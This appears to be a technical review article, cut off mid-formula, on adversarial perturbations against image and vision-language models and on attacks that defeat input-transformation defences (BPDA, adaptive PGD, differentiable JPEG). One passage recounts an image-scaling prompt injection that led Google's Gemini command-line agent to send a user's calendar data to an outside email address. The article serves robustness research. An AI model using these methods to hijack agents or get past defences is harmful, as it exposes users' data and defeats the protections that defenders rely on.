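# Adaptive attacks on input-transformation defences: evaluating against an attacker who knows the defence, and the cost of stronger settings

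## Adversarial perturbations and defences that transform the input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Usually the input is a photograph. The attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the model misidentifies what the photograph shows, often with high confidence. An input-transformation defence compresses, blurs, shifts or regenerates the image before it reaches the model, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern while keeping the picture recognisable. Researchers have tested such defences since at least 2016. Attackers later defeated many of the early versions by designing perturbations around the transformation, but the approach remains appealing because it doesn't require changing the model.

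### How an attacker builds a perturbation

Most digital images store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the furthest the attacker may move any one of those numbers. Under a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. The cap applies to each number separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once. In notation, δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖∞ is its largest entry in absolute value (the maximum norm), and the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Other norms permit other kinds of change. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) explains that the ℓ0 norm leads to changes in only a few elements.

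A perturbation budget of 8/255 is a common choice for changes that people do not notice. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that read photographs and rendered shop pages, uses this budget for its "imperceptible" tier and adds a "perceptible" tier at 64/255, about a quarter of the pixel range. Even at 64/255, the study's two annotators identified the perturbed products at least as accurately as the clean ones.

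*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such a small change matters to a model that copes with ordinary camera noise. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes push the total the same way. The total then shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the total moves by about 47. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by about 0.12, because the changes mostly cancel out.

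Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the model's loss (its measure of error) with respect to the input, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, one such step with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

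Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats that step with a shorter stride. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the attack as a search for the δ within the budget that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the clean image and y for the right answer. The loop runs as follows:

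1. Start at the clean image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and clip any value that falls outside the valid pixel range.
4. Return to step 2 until the loss stops rising.

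In one line, with Π for the projection:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

With a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel that starts at 120 and whose gradient stays positive moves to 122, 124, 126 and then 128, where it stays. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer runs the same loop but lowers the loss on that answer.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture depends on a usable gradient, which many input transformations remove.

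### Why pixels give an attacker more room than words

A vision-language model takes pictures and text together and writes text in reply. Its language part operates on tokens. In the standard design, as Vo describes it in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), text tokens come from a finite vocabulary, while an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a vector of continuous numbers. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896×896 image into patches of 14×14 pixels, which gives 4,096 vectors. The model averages these down to 256 visual tokens and projects them to the input width of its language part. The model in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) instead joins each 2×2 block of vectors, so a 448×448 image becomes 196 tokens, which enter the language model in the same way as word embeddings.

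Every step from the image's pixels to the model's reply is differentiable, so the gradient of the reply reaches each pixel. PGD therefore works much as it does on an image classifier, with a loss that falls as the attacker's chosen text becomes more likely. Text is discrete, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens and search through combinations of them. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) report that their image attacks succeeded on every open multimodal model they tried, while the better of two text attacks solved only 11% of test cases in which brute force had already found a solution. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) points out that swapped words are also easier for a person to spot. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video, although their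 survey covers only multimodal models, which skews the count towards images and video.

### The families of transformation

An undefended system computes f(x), where f is the model and x is the input image. A defended system computes f(g(x)), where g is the transformation. Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, distinguish two uses of g. It can strip the perturbation out of the image, or it can make the network's gradient hard to estimate, so that PGD has no reliable gradient to follow. Many transformations do some of both. The distinction matters because making the gradient hard to estimate only makes adversarial perturbations harder to find, and they still exist.

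JPEG compression divides the image into small blocks, rewrites each block as a sum of low- and high-frequency waves, and rounds the amount of each wave, most coarsely at high frequencies. The rounding is supposed to erase faint, fine-grained patterns. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that compression often reversed most of the damage from small fast-gradient-sign perturbations but could not undo larger ones. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the gain to the loss of high-frequency content. That loss is probably only part of the explanation. Lin and colleagues predicted how much of each perturbation the rounding would undo, and the prediction correlated only weakly with the accuracy they then measured (0.19 on photographs containing text,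 0.26 on shop pages).

Bit-depth reduction also rounds, but it rounds the pixel values directly. Cutting 8 bits to 3 leaves eight levels, about 36 steps apart on the 0–255 scale, so rounding usually removes a change of 8. But about 44% of the scale lies within 8 steps of a rounding boundary, and a value pushed across a boundary jumps by about 36.

Blurring replaces each pixel with the average or the median of its neighbours, and the median discards isolated outliers. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again has a similar smoothing effect. Both methods are meant to remove fine detail, but they can also remove small print.

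Random cropping, resizing and padding preserve much of the perturbation but move it. Because the attacker fitted it to exact pixel positions, the move is meant to stop it from working. A version tested in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack* (2026) resizes the image to a random square between 299 and 331 pixels wide, places it on a 331×331 canvas of zeros, and scales the result back to the model's input size.

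Added noise is meant to mask the attacker's pattern with random variation that the model can tolerate. Purification regenerates the image with a generative model, typically by adding noise and then removing it, so that the output resembles the natural images in that model's training data.

Each family has a strength setting, a number the defender can raise to destroy more of the perturbation, which also destroys more of the picture. The filter width below comes from *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), the image sizes from the resize-and-pad defence just described, and the other values from Lin and colleagues.

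| Transformation | Strength setting | Stronger when | Values in recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality | Lower | 10 to 95 |
| Bit-depth reduction | Bits kept per colour value | Fewer | 2 to 7 |
| Blur | Filter width | Wider | 5 pixels |
| Random resizing and padding | Range of sizes | Wider | 299 to 331 pixels |
| Added noise | Standard deviation | Larger | 1/255 to 32/255 |
| Purification | Noise level, as a share of the full noising process | Higher | 0.2 and 0.4 |

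Defenders also combine transformations. *MOAT* (2026), a defence against perturbations that slow a vision model down, chains random resizing, a median filter and JPEG compression, each meant to disrupt a different property of the attack. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* runs 31 transformed copies of every image through the model alongside the original.

### The original case for the idea

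The main alternative to input transformation was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and trains it to answer the attacked images correctly. This takes a lot of computation. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that if each attack takes T gradient steps, every training batch needs T + 1 forward and backward passes instead of one. Adversarial training also doesn't suit the many users who now take a large pretrained vision model and leave its weights frozen, which *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives as an argument for transformations. A JPEG step takes almost no computation and can be placed in front of any model.

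Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, made the early case for these defences using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, a standard classifier. They tried two elaborate transformations and three simple ones: averaging the model's predictions over 30 random crops, reducing the images' bit depth to 3 bits, and JPEG compression at quality 75. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) still uses the 3-bit and JPEG settings as comparison defences.

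Total-variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixel values and looks for the simplest image z that agrees with the rest. It minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where M marks the values it kept, TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, fixes how much smoothness counts. A faint perturbation adds variation without adding shape, so the simplest image tends to leave it out. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5×5 patches, choosing each from a database of a million clean patches by its resemblance to the original. None of the attacker's pixels reach the model, although they still influence which patches the algorithm picks.

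Guo and colleagues then ran four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, an iterated version of it, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length relative to the image, so their figures cannot be converted to a budget such as 8/255. In the simplest test, the attacker knew the model but not the defence, and the defender added the transformation without retraining the model. Without a defence, the classifier failed on nearly every attacked image. Averaging over crops raised its accuracy to 40–60%, compared with a ceiling of 76% on clean images, while total-variation minimisation and quilting raised it to 30–40%. Quilting also greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

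The defences did better with networks trained on transformed images. When the attacker built perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 but the defender used one of these retrained networks, quilting withstood 80–90% of attacks. When the attacker had the retrained network but still did not know about the transformation, JPEG and bit-depth reduction did poorly and the other three transformations did better. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly with each of these three, and with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbations made against several other models.

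| Attack | Cropping | Total-variation minimisation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
| Fast gradient sign | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| Iterated fast gradient sign | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

From these experiments Guo and colleagues claimed that their best defence eliminated 60% of strong attacks by an attacker who knew the model, and 90% by one who did not. The figures stand as a record of the experiments, but they support less than the usual summary of the idea, which is that it is effective, works with any model, and needs little computation and no retraining. The defences that needed no retraining were the weaker ones, and the retrained networks were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50.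 Total-variation minimisation also takes a fair amount of computation, since it solves an optimisation problem for every image, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The comparison with adversarial training favours the transformations, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained defence but did not know that a transformation was being used. Guo and colleagues acknowledged this advantage.

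They expected their two preferred defences, total-variation minimisation and quilting, to withstand a better-informed attacker. Both are hard to differentiate, and both involve random choices, so a single perturbation has to work against a whole distribution of possible outputs. They thought median filtering was likely to be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They did not test these expectations, and left attacks designed around the transformations to future work. Other researchers built such attacks within a year.

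## What the attacker is assumed to know

Guo and colleagues tested their transformations against an attacker who did not know about them. How much that test is worth depends on the threat model, which states which attacker a defence should stop. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say a threat model should cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that nobody can properly falsify a defence's claims without one. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular answer, and the perturbation budget limits how much they can change the input. The attacker's knowledge is harder to specify, partly because papers use the same words for very different attackers.

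### White-box, grey-box and black-box

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and the defence. If the defence is random, the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draw. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses this definition. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the defence. A black-box attacker knows neither, and must learn from the system's outputs or from other data. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes black-box attackers who see a score for every class, those who see only the final label, and those who never query the system and instead train a substitute model on the same data.

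Many papers use these terms differently. Lin and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who has the weights and can compute gradients but does not know that the defender transforms each image. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) calls the same attacker black-box. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) presents a defence that checks whether a model reads an image consistently across ten transformed copies. It calls two of its attacks white-box because they use the vision encoder's weights, although neither takes the ten transformations into account. *Forbid Your Attention* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" more strictly, for an attacker who sees only text replies and may send at most 100 queries per image.

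| Source | Term | Model's weights | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | White-box | Known | Known, except for the random draw |
| Kadvil and colleagues | White-box | Known for the vision encoder | Ignored by the attack |
| Lin and colleagues | Grey-box | Known | Unknown |
| Malik and colleagues | Black-box | Known | Unknown |
| Liu and colleagues | Black-box | Unknown | Unknown |

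A reader learns very little from the claim that a defence "resists black-box attacks". For example, Malik and colleagues report that random transformations lift an ordinary model from near zero to the level of specially trained ones, which is a grey-box result.

### Robust accuracy is a worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the defended system still answers correctly when the attacker picks the worst perturbation in the budget. With f for the model and g for the transformation, as before:

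RA(ε) = E(x,y) [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1{ f(g(x + δ)) = y } ]

The term 1{…} is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E(x,y) averages over images x with right answers y. One successful δ makes the minimum 0 for that image. Finding the true minimum is usually intractable for a large network, so evaluators run an attack and count the images the network still gets right. Because the attack may miss a perturbation that works, the count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

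If the evaluator computes the attack on f alone, the attack finds a perturbation δ_f that makes the loss of f(x + δ_f) large. The evaluator then measures how often f(g(x + δ_f)) is right. The result is still an upper bound on RA(ε), but it estimates how well perturbations made for f transfer to f(g(·)). Running the attack for longer doesn't fix this, because the attack is converging on the worst perturbation for f alone.

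Suppose a model computes x₁ − 0.5x₂ from two pixels, the defence replaces both pixels with their average, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence would add 8 to x₁ and subtract 8 from x₂, which changes the undefended model's output by 12. Averaging cancels this perturbation completely, so a test that used only this attack would wrongly suggest that the defence reduces the worst-case change to 0. An attacker who knows about the averaging would instead add 8 to both pixels. Averaging leaves that perturbation intact, and the output changes by 4. The defence therefore reduces the worst-case change from 12 to 4.

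### The defender commits first

In the formula, f and g are fixed before the minimum over δ is taken, so the defender commits first and the attacker then optimises against that choice. Adversarial training has the same structure. Malik and colleagues formulate it as choosing the model's weights to minimise the average loss under the worst perturbation, so each candidate set of weights is evaluated against an attack made for it.

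This order is a fair description of deployment, because a released defence treats images in the same way until its next update, while an attacker can work on a single image for weeks. Athalye and colleagues also point out that one working attack is enough to show that someone can bypass a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

It is easy to reverse the order by accident. An evaluator generates a set of attacked images once, tries several transformations or strength settings on them, and reports the best. The defender has now moved second. If A(g, δ) is the accuracy of defence g under perturbation δ, then

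max over g of min over δ of A(g, δ) ≤ min over δ of max over g of A(g, δ)

so letting the defender respond to a fixed attack can only make the number look better, never worse.

### Should evaluators assume full knowledge?

One objection to a white-box test is that real attackers rarely know the pipeline, and there is good evidence that this makes their attacks weaker. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) notes that most real-world systems expose neither gradients nor confidence scores. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found that a single preprocessor in front of a classifier made leading query-based attacks up to seven times less effective when the attacker ignored it. The argument for assuming full knowledge anyway has four premises of unequal strength.

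Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in 1883, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The reason is that a defender can replace a leaked key in moments, but would have to invent a new defence to replace a leaked algorithm. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and consider it unreasonable to rely on a secret defence algorithm, even against attackers who lack the model's weights. A cipher can meet this standard because it has far too many keys to try. A JPEG defence has no real key, since its quality setting takes only about 100 values and an attacker can prepare for all of them at once. The principle is a rule for designers, not a description of what any particular attacker knows.

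**Open-weight models behind products.** Lin and colleagues argue that anyone who supplies content to a web page can craft a perturbation using the open model behind an agent that reads the page. Kadvil and colleagues make a similar point about public vision encoders such as CLIP, which many systems share. This premise is solid where it applies, but it gives the attacker only the model f and not the transformation g, so on its own it supports only a grey-box test. It is also weaker for closed models. Liu and colleagues produced their exact target text on 85–90% of images when they had full access to open models, and on 49–65% when they had only the replies of closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but losing access to the weights seems to make the attack less successful without coming close to stopping it.

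Attackers can learn about a hidden transformation by sending it test images. The security firm Trail of Bits describes doing this in its account of attacks on commercial products, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). It used checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, and the distortions usually revealed both the resizing algorithm and the software library that implemented it. Sitawarin and colleagues also built an attack that identifies which preprocessors a service uses. Their attacks that accounted for known preprocessors outperformed those that did not.

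Probing is risky for the attacker in some settings. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, 2023) reports that attacks relying on final labels send many queries that a security filter would flag, and that flagged queries can get an account throttled or suspended. This is an obstacle to building a perturbation by trial and error, but probably less of one to fingerprinting, since a checkerboard is not harmful content.

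An attacker does not always need to discover the secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a detector that reads only certain bytes of each file and an attacker who does not know which ones. This significantly reduced the success of attacks built on a released version of the model, but once the perturbation exceeded the size used in training, success still approached 100%.

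A defence that withstands every perturbation in the budget also withstands those a less informed attacker finds. A defence tested only against the less informed attacker may still fail on other perturbations. Carlini and colleagues add that random testing is a poor way to find rare failures, because a million random trials have under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A deliberate search for the worst case can do much better.

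Mahmood and colleagues object that white-box robustness does not imply black-box robustness. If a defence only spoils the gradients, an attacker who doesn't use them may do better than one who does. This is correct about measured robustness, but the true worst case already includes every perturbation a black-box attacker could find within the same budget. A white-box evaluation should therefore also try attacks that need no gradients. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, seven of nine defences gave only marginal improvements, below 25%, over an undefended network, even though the attackers never saw the trained weights.

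Together, the premises strongly support requiring a white-box result, but they give weaker support to Carlini and colleagues' further claim that there is "no justification" for studying an attacker unaware of the defence. A company running a closed model with strict query limits has good reason to want to know how today's attackers would fare. The grey-box figure measures this, but only until an attacker learns about the defence. It gives little information about what happens afterwards, and the defender may not notice that an attacker has learned about it.

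### Keeping a method secret and keeping a draw secret

Even when the attacker is assumed to know the defence fully, the defender may keep some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can replace such a secret easily and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for every input meets both conditions. With the resize-and-pad defence, for example, the attacker may know the range of sizes, but not which of the roughly 12,500 combinations of size and position the next image will get.

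A random value gives much weaker protection if it is drawn once and then reused. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a fixed random vector added to a classifier's output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Similarly, if a resizing defence picks one size at installation and keeps it, an attacker can use test images to work out the size.

In the formula, a fresh draw r goes inside the minimum, since the attacker has to choose δ before the defender draws r:

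RA(ε) = E(x,y) [ min over δ of E(r) [ 1{ f(g_r(x + δ)) = y } ] ]

If the attacker could see the random draw r before choosing a perturbation, the minimum over perturbations would move inside the average over r, and robust accuracy would be the same or lower. The difference is the robust accuracy gained by keeping r secret. It can be small, because a single perturbation may work for most draws.

### Four different attacks called "adaptive"

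In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use the term "adaptive" only for attacks designed to target a given defence. They report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Others have since applied the term to attacks that involve much less adaptation.

Some attacks are hardened only against generic transformations. The attacker crops, rescales or compresses the image at random while optimising, so that the perturbation survives ordinary handling. Kadvil and colleagues call M-Attack adaptive because it includes cropping, although its designers did not aim it at Kadvil and colleagues' defence. M-Attack defeats a defence made only of crops. With that defence, captions scored 0.359 for similarity to human captions, against 0.360 with no defence and 0.722 on clean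 images. With Kadvil and colleagues' mixture of transformations, the score was 0.673, but an attacker who had optimised against the whole mixture might have lowered it considerably.

An attacker may instead know the type of defence but not its setting. Lin and colleagues hardened perturbations against JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95 and tested them on photographs containing text, with a budget of 8/255. A defence at quality 20, well below that range, kept 66.9% accuracy. When they added an attack hardened on qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57.1%. At quality 50, close to the original range, the extra attack made almost no difference. Heavy compression therefore seemed stronger at first partly because the attacker had prepared for lighter compression.

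The worst-case formula requires an attack optimised through the exact defence at its actual setting. Lin and colleagues also ran this attack on shop pages, with a larger budget, and it cut accuracy under the JPEG defence at quality 60 from 40.0% to 8.3%. Tramèr and colleagues warn that reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence is not enough, and advise including preprocessing functions in the attacked system wherever possible.

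Finally, an attacker can adapt through repeated queries alone. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts from a heavily altered image that the system gets wrong. It then moves step by step towards the original, keeping only changes that leave the answer wrong. Every query passes through the hidden transformation g, so the attack adjusts to g without the attacker knowing what it is. Mahmood and colleagues use "adaptive black-box" for a different procedure, in which the attacker has the defended system label a set of training images, trains a substitute model on those labels, and attacks the substitute. Both are reasonable tests of an attacker with limited access, but if either fails, that is only weak evidence that the defence would survive an attacker who knows it.

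### The model's own preprocessing belongs in the test

Services nearly always process inputs before passing them to a deployed model, whether or not anyone intended this as a defence. They resize, crop and recompress images to fit the model's input. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore argue for evaluating the whole pipeline. If the service applies its own resizing step h after the defence g, the system under test is f(h(g(x + δ))).

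Where the attacker can act also matters. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes an attacker who alters the image before the preprocessing filters from one who alters the filters' output, and considers the first more realistic. An attacker who uploads a photograph is in the first position and can also choose the image's dimensions. An image that already has the model's input size may pass through the resizing step unchanged, while a larger one has extra pixels in which to hide something.

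Image-scaling attacks exploit those extra pixels. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) states that the attacker's image A must be indistinguishable from a harmless source image S at full size and must match a different target image T after the system shrinks it.

Erwin Quiring and colleagues traced the cause of image-scaling attacks in a 2020 paper, *Adversarial Preprocessing*. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) summarises their finding that scaling algorithms do not give every pixel equal weight. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest algorithm, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Shrinking an image from 1,000 to 250 pixels on each side keeps one pixel in 16, so an attacker who rewrites about 6% of the upload controls the model's entire input. The attacker needs to know only the algorithm and the target size,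 and nothing about the model. Even a network perfectly robust to small perturbations would fail, because it would correctly process the attacker's image instead of the original.

Trail of Bits made images that looked harmless at full size but revealed written instructions when scaled down. In Google's Gemini command-line tool, with a connected automation service in its default configuration, one such image caused the agent to send a user's calendar data to an outside email address without asking for confirmation. The attack also worked on other products, including Google Assistant and Vertex AI Studio, whose interface showed the user the full-size image rather than the scaled-down version the model received.

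Sources disagree about how serious image-scaling attacks are. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concludes that they are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some preprocessing methods on popular platforms are vulnerable by default. Area scaling is one known preventive measure. Five years later, however, Trail of Bits still found major products vulnerable. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that most scaling defences fail against a query-based attack that exploits the scaler, its defence and the model together, so fixing the scaler alone may not be enough.

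A cap of 8/255 per pixel excludes most image-scaling attacks, because they make large changes to a small number of pixels. A good score under that cap is therefore no evidence of protection against them. A defence that shrinks images also adds its own scaler, which an attacker may be able to exploit. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), a talk on the same attacks, extends the concern to dithering and audio transformations in its abstract.

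## Attacking transformations that give no usable gradient

A worst-case test runs PGD through the whole defended system f(g(x)), so it needs the gradients of both the transformation g and the model f. Many transformations have no useful gradient, which Guo and colleagues regarded as a strength. They saw it as a weakness of adversarial training that attackers can compute gradients through the trained network. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker can often replace the missing gradient with a rough substitute, and that most of the defences they studied failed when attacked this way.

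### How a defence hides its gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial inputs themselves. Some networks learn it as a side effect of training. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design guarantees gradient masking, and name three forms.

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong. The usual cause is rounding, whose output stays constant over small input changes and then jumps. Numerical instability can also cause them, as can a function that is differentiable on paper but whose gradient gives an attacker no useful direction. An example is the distance to an image's nearest neighbours, because the neighbours change as the attacker alters the image.

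Stochastic gradients come from random choices at test time. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so attackers average gradients over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient at every step. If each of 100 steps scales it by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it remains, and if each scales it by 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold.

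### A one-pixel example

Suppose a model takes a single value between 0 and 1 and outputs A below 0.5 and B otherwise. The defence is a quantiser that rounds the value to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before the model receives it. The input 0.30 becomes 0.25, and the model outputs A.

An attacker who wants the model to answer B tries to raise the value that reaches it. If the attacker raises the input from 0.30 to 0.301, the quantiser still outputs 0.25. The true gradient is therefore zero, so PGD leaves the input at 0.30. An evaluator who stopped there would record the input as robust.

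Now the attacker keeps the real quantiser but treats its derivative as 1. By this calculation, a higher input gives a higher output, so the attacker uses a budget of 0.10 to raise the input to 0.40. The quantiser rounds this to 0.50, and the model answers B.

The quantiser made this input easier to attack. The attacker needs to change it by only 0.075, instead of the 0.20 needed to reach 0.50 without the quantiser, because every value from 0.375 upwards rounds to at least 0.50. The quantiser has effectively shifted the boundary between the classes from 0.5 to 0.375, which makes inputs in class A easier to attack and inputs in class B harder.

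A stronger setting doesn't fix the defence. If the quantiser rounds to the nearest 0.5, it changes the clean input 0.30 to 0.50, and the model gets it wrong even without an attack.

### From the identity stand-in to BPDA

For a whole image, the chain rule splits the gradient of the defended system into two factors:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z)), evaluated at z = g(x)

The first factor, J_g, lists how much each output pixel of the transformation changes with each input pixel. The second factor is the model's gradient at the transformed image, which the attacker can compute. For a rounding step, every entry of J_g is zero, so the product is zero whatever the model's gradient is.

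Most of these defences try to return the same picture without the perturbation, so g(x) ≈ x. Athalye and colleagues therefore replace J_g with the derivative of the identity function, which passes every pixel through unchanged. The first factor disappears, and one PGD step becomes:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇_z L(θ, z, y)) ], with z = g(x(t))

The attacker transforms the image with the real defence, computes the model's gradient at the transformed image, and uses that gradient to update the original image. This method is called the straight-through estimator, and engineers already used it to train networks that contain rounding.

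Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is the general version. The attacker chooses any differentiable function h that approximates g, then uses g on the forward pass and the derivatives of h on the backward pass. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on ten levels becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 as the pixel value rises, and h replaces that jump with a gradual ramp.

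The forward pass usually has to use the real transformation. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a defence that regenerates the image. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack, because each step follows an approximate gradient.

### When the approximation is valid

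Two functions can have similar outputs but very different slopes. The quantiser in the example never differs from the identity by more than 0.125, yet its slope is 0 almost everywhere and the identity's is 1. The substitution works because the attacker moves far enough to cross rounding boundaries, and over such distances the quantiser's output rises about as fast as its input. For a stand-in to work, therefore, moving in the direction it gives must usually raise the real loss over distances comparable to the budget.

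A mirror flip fails this condition if the stand-in is the identity, because the gradient for the left side of the picture ends up on the right. Averaging can fail it too, as the earlier two-pixel model x₁ − 0.5x₂ shows. With the identity as stand-in, the attacker chooses the perturbation that averaging cancels. The exact gradient through the averaging is 0.25 for both pixels and leads to a perturbation that survives. Because averaging is differentiable, the attacker already has this exact gradient, and using BPDA only discards information.

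The evaluation of Sabre, a preprocessing defence, contained the same error. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that Sabre was already differentiable, but its evaluation code wrapped it in BPDA, using the identity function as a stand-in. Removing the wrapper, a one-line change, cut accuracy on handwritten digits to below 5% at a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range. When the number of attack steps was also raised from 7 to 100, accuracy fell to 0%. The same fix cut accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) at a budget of 8/255.

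### A JPEG compressor with a gradient

JPEG shows how much the choice of stand-in matters. In 2017, shortly before BPDA, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, described a version of JPEG that attackers can differentiate. The compressor separates brightness from colour, averages the two colour channels over squares of 2×2 pixels, cuts each channel into 8×8 blocks, and rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, one for each wave pattern. All these steps have ordinary derivatives. The compressor then divides each coefficient C by an entry Q from a table and rounds the result, and the decoder multiplies by Q again:

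C′ = Q · round(C / Q)

Only the rounding blocks the gradient. In Shin and Song's brightness table for quality 50, Q is 12 for one of the lowest frequencies and 99 for the highest. Both values double at quality 25.

These entries determine which changes survive. A coefficient that starts at 0 returns to 0 unless the attacker moves it by more than Q/2, which is 6 at the low frequency and 49.5 at the high one. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker who uses a whole block to change a single frequency can move its coefficient by about 53. That is more than four rounding steps at the low frequency but barely enough for one at the high frequency. An attack that accounts for JPEG should therefore make most of its changes at low and middle frequencies.

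The simplest differentiable version of JPEG uses straight-through rounding, which rounds normally on the forward pass and treats the derivative of rounding as 1 on the backward pass. Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) use it in *MetaCloak-JPEG* to perturb face photographs so that others cannot easily train an image generator on them. They found that the gradient was exactly zero through standard JPEG but non-zero at every pixel with straight-through rounding. Heavy compression still made the gradients noisy, so they began at quality 95 and gradually extended the range down to 50. They tested only four images. They believe they were the first to route gradients through compression in this way, although Shin and Song had attacked JPEG through a differentiable approximation nine years earlier.

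Straight-through rounding gives the attacker less information than it may seem to. On the backward pass, the division by Q cancels the multiplication by Q, and the wave transform cancels its inverse. The gradient through the whole compressor is therefore the identity, apart from the averaging of the colour channels, which Fardin and colleagues' version leaves out. The backward pass doesn't favour the frequencies that survive compression, so the attack gets information about them only by computing the loss on the compressed image.

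Shin and Song instead replaced the rounding with a smooth function:

round(x) + (x − round(x))³
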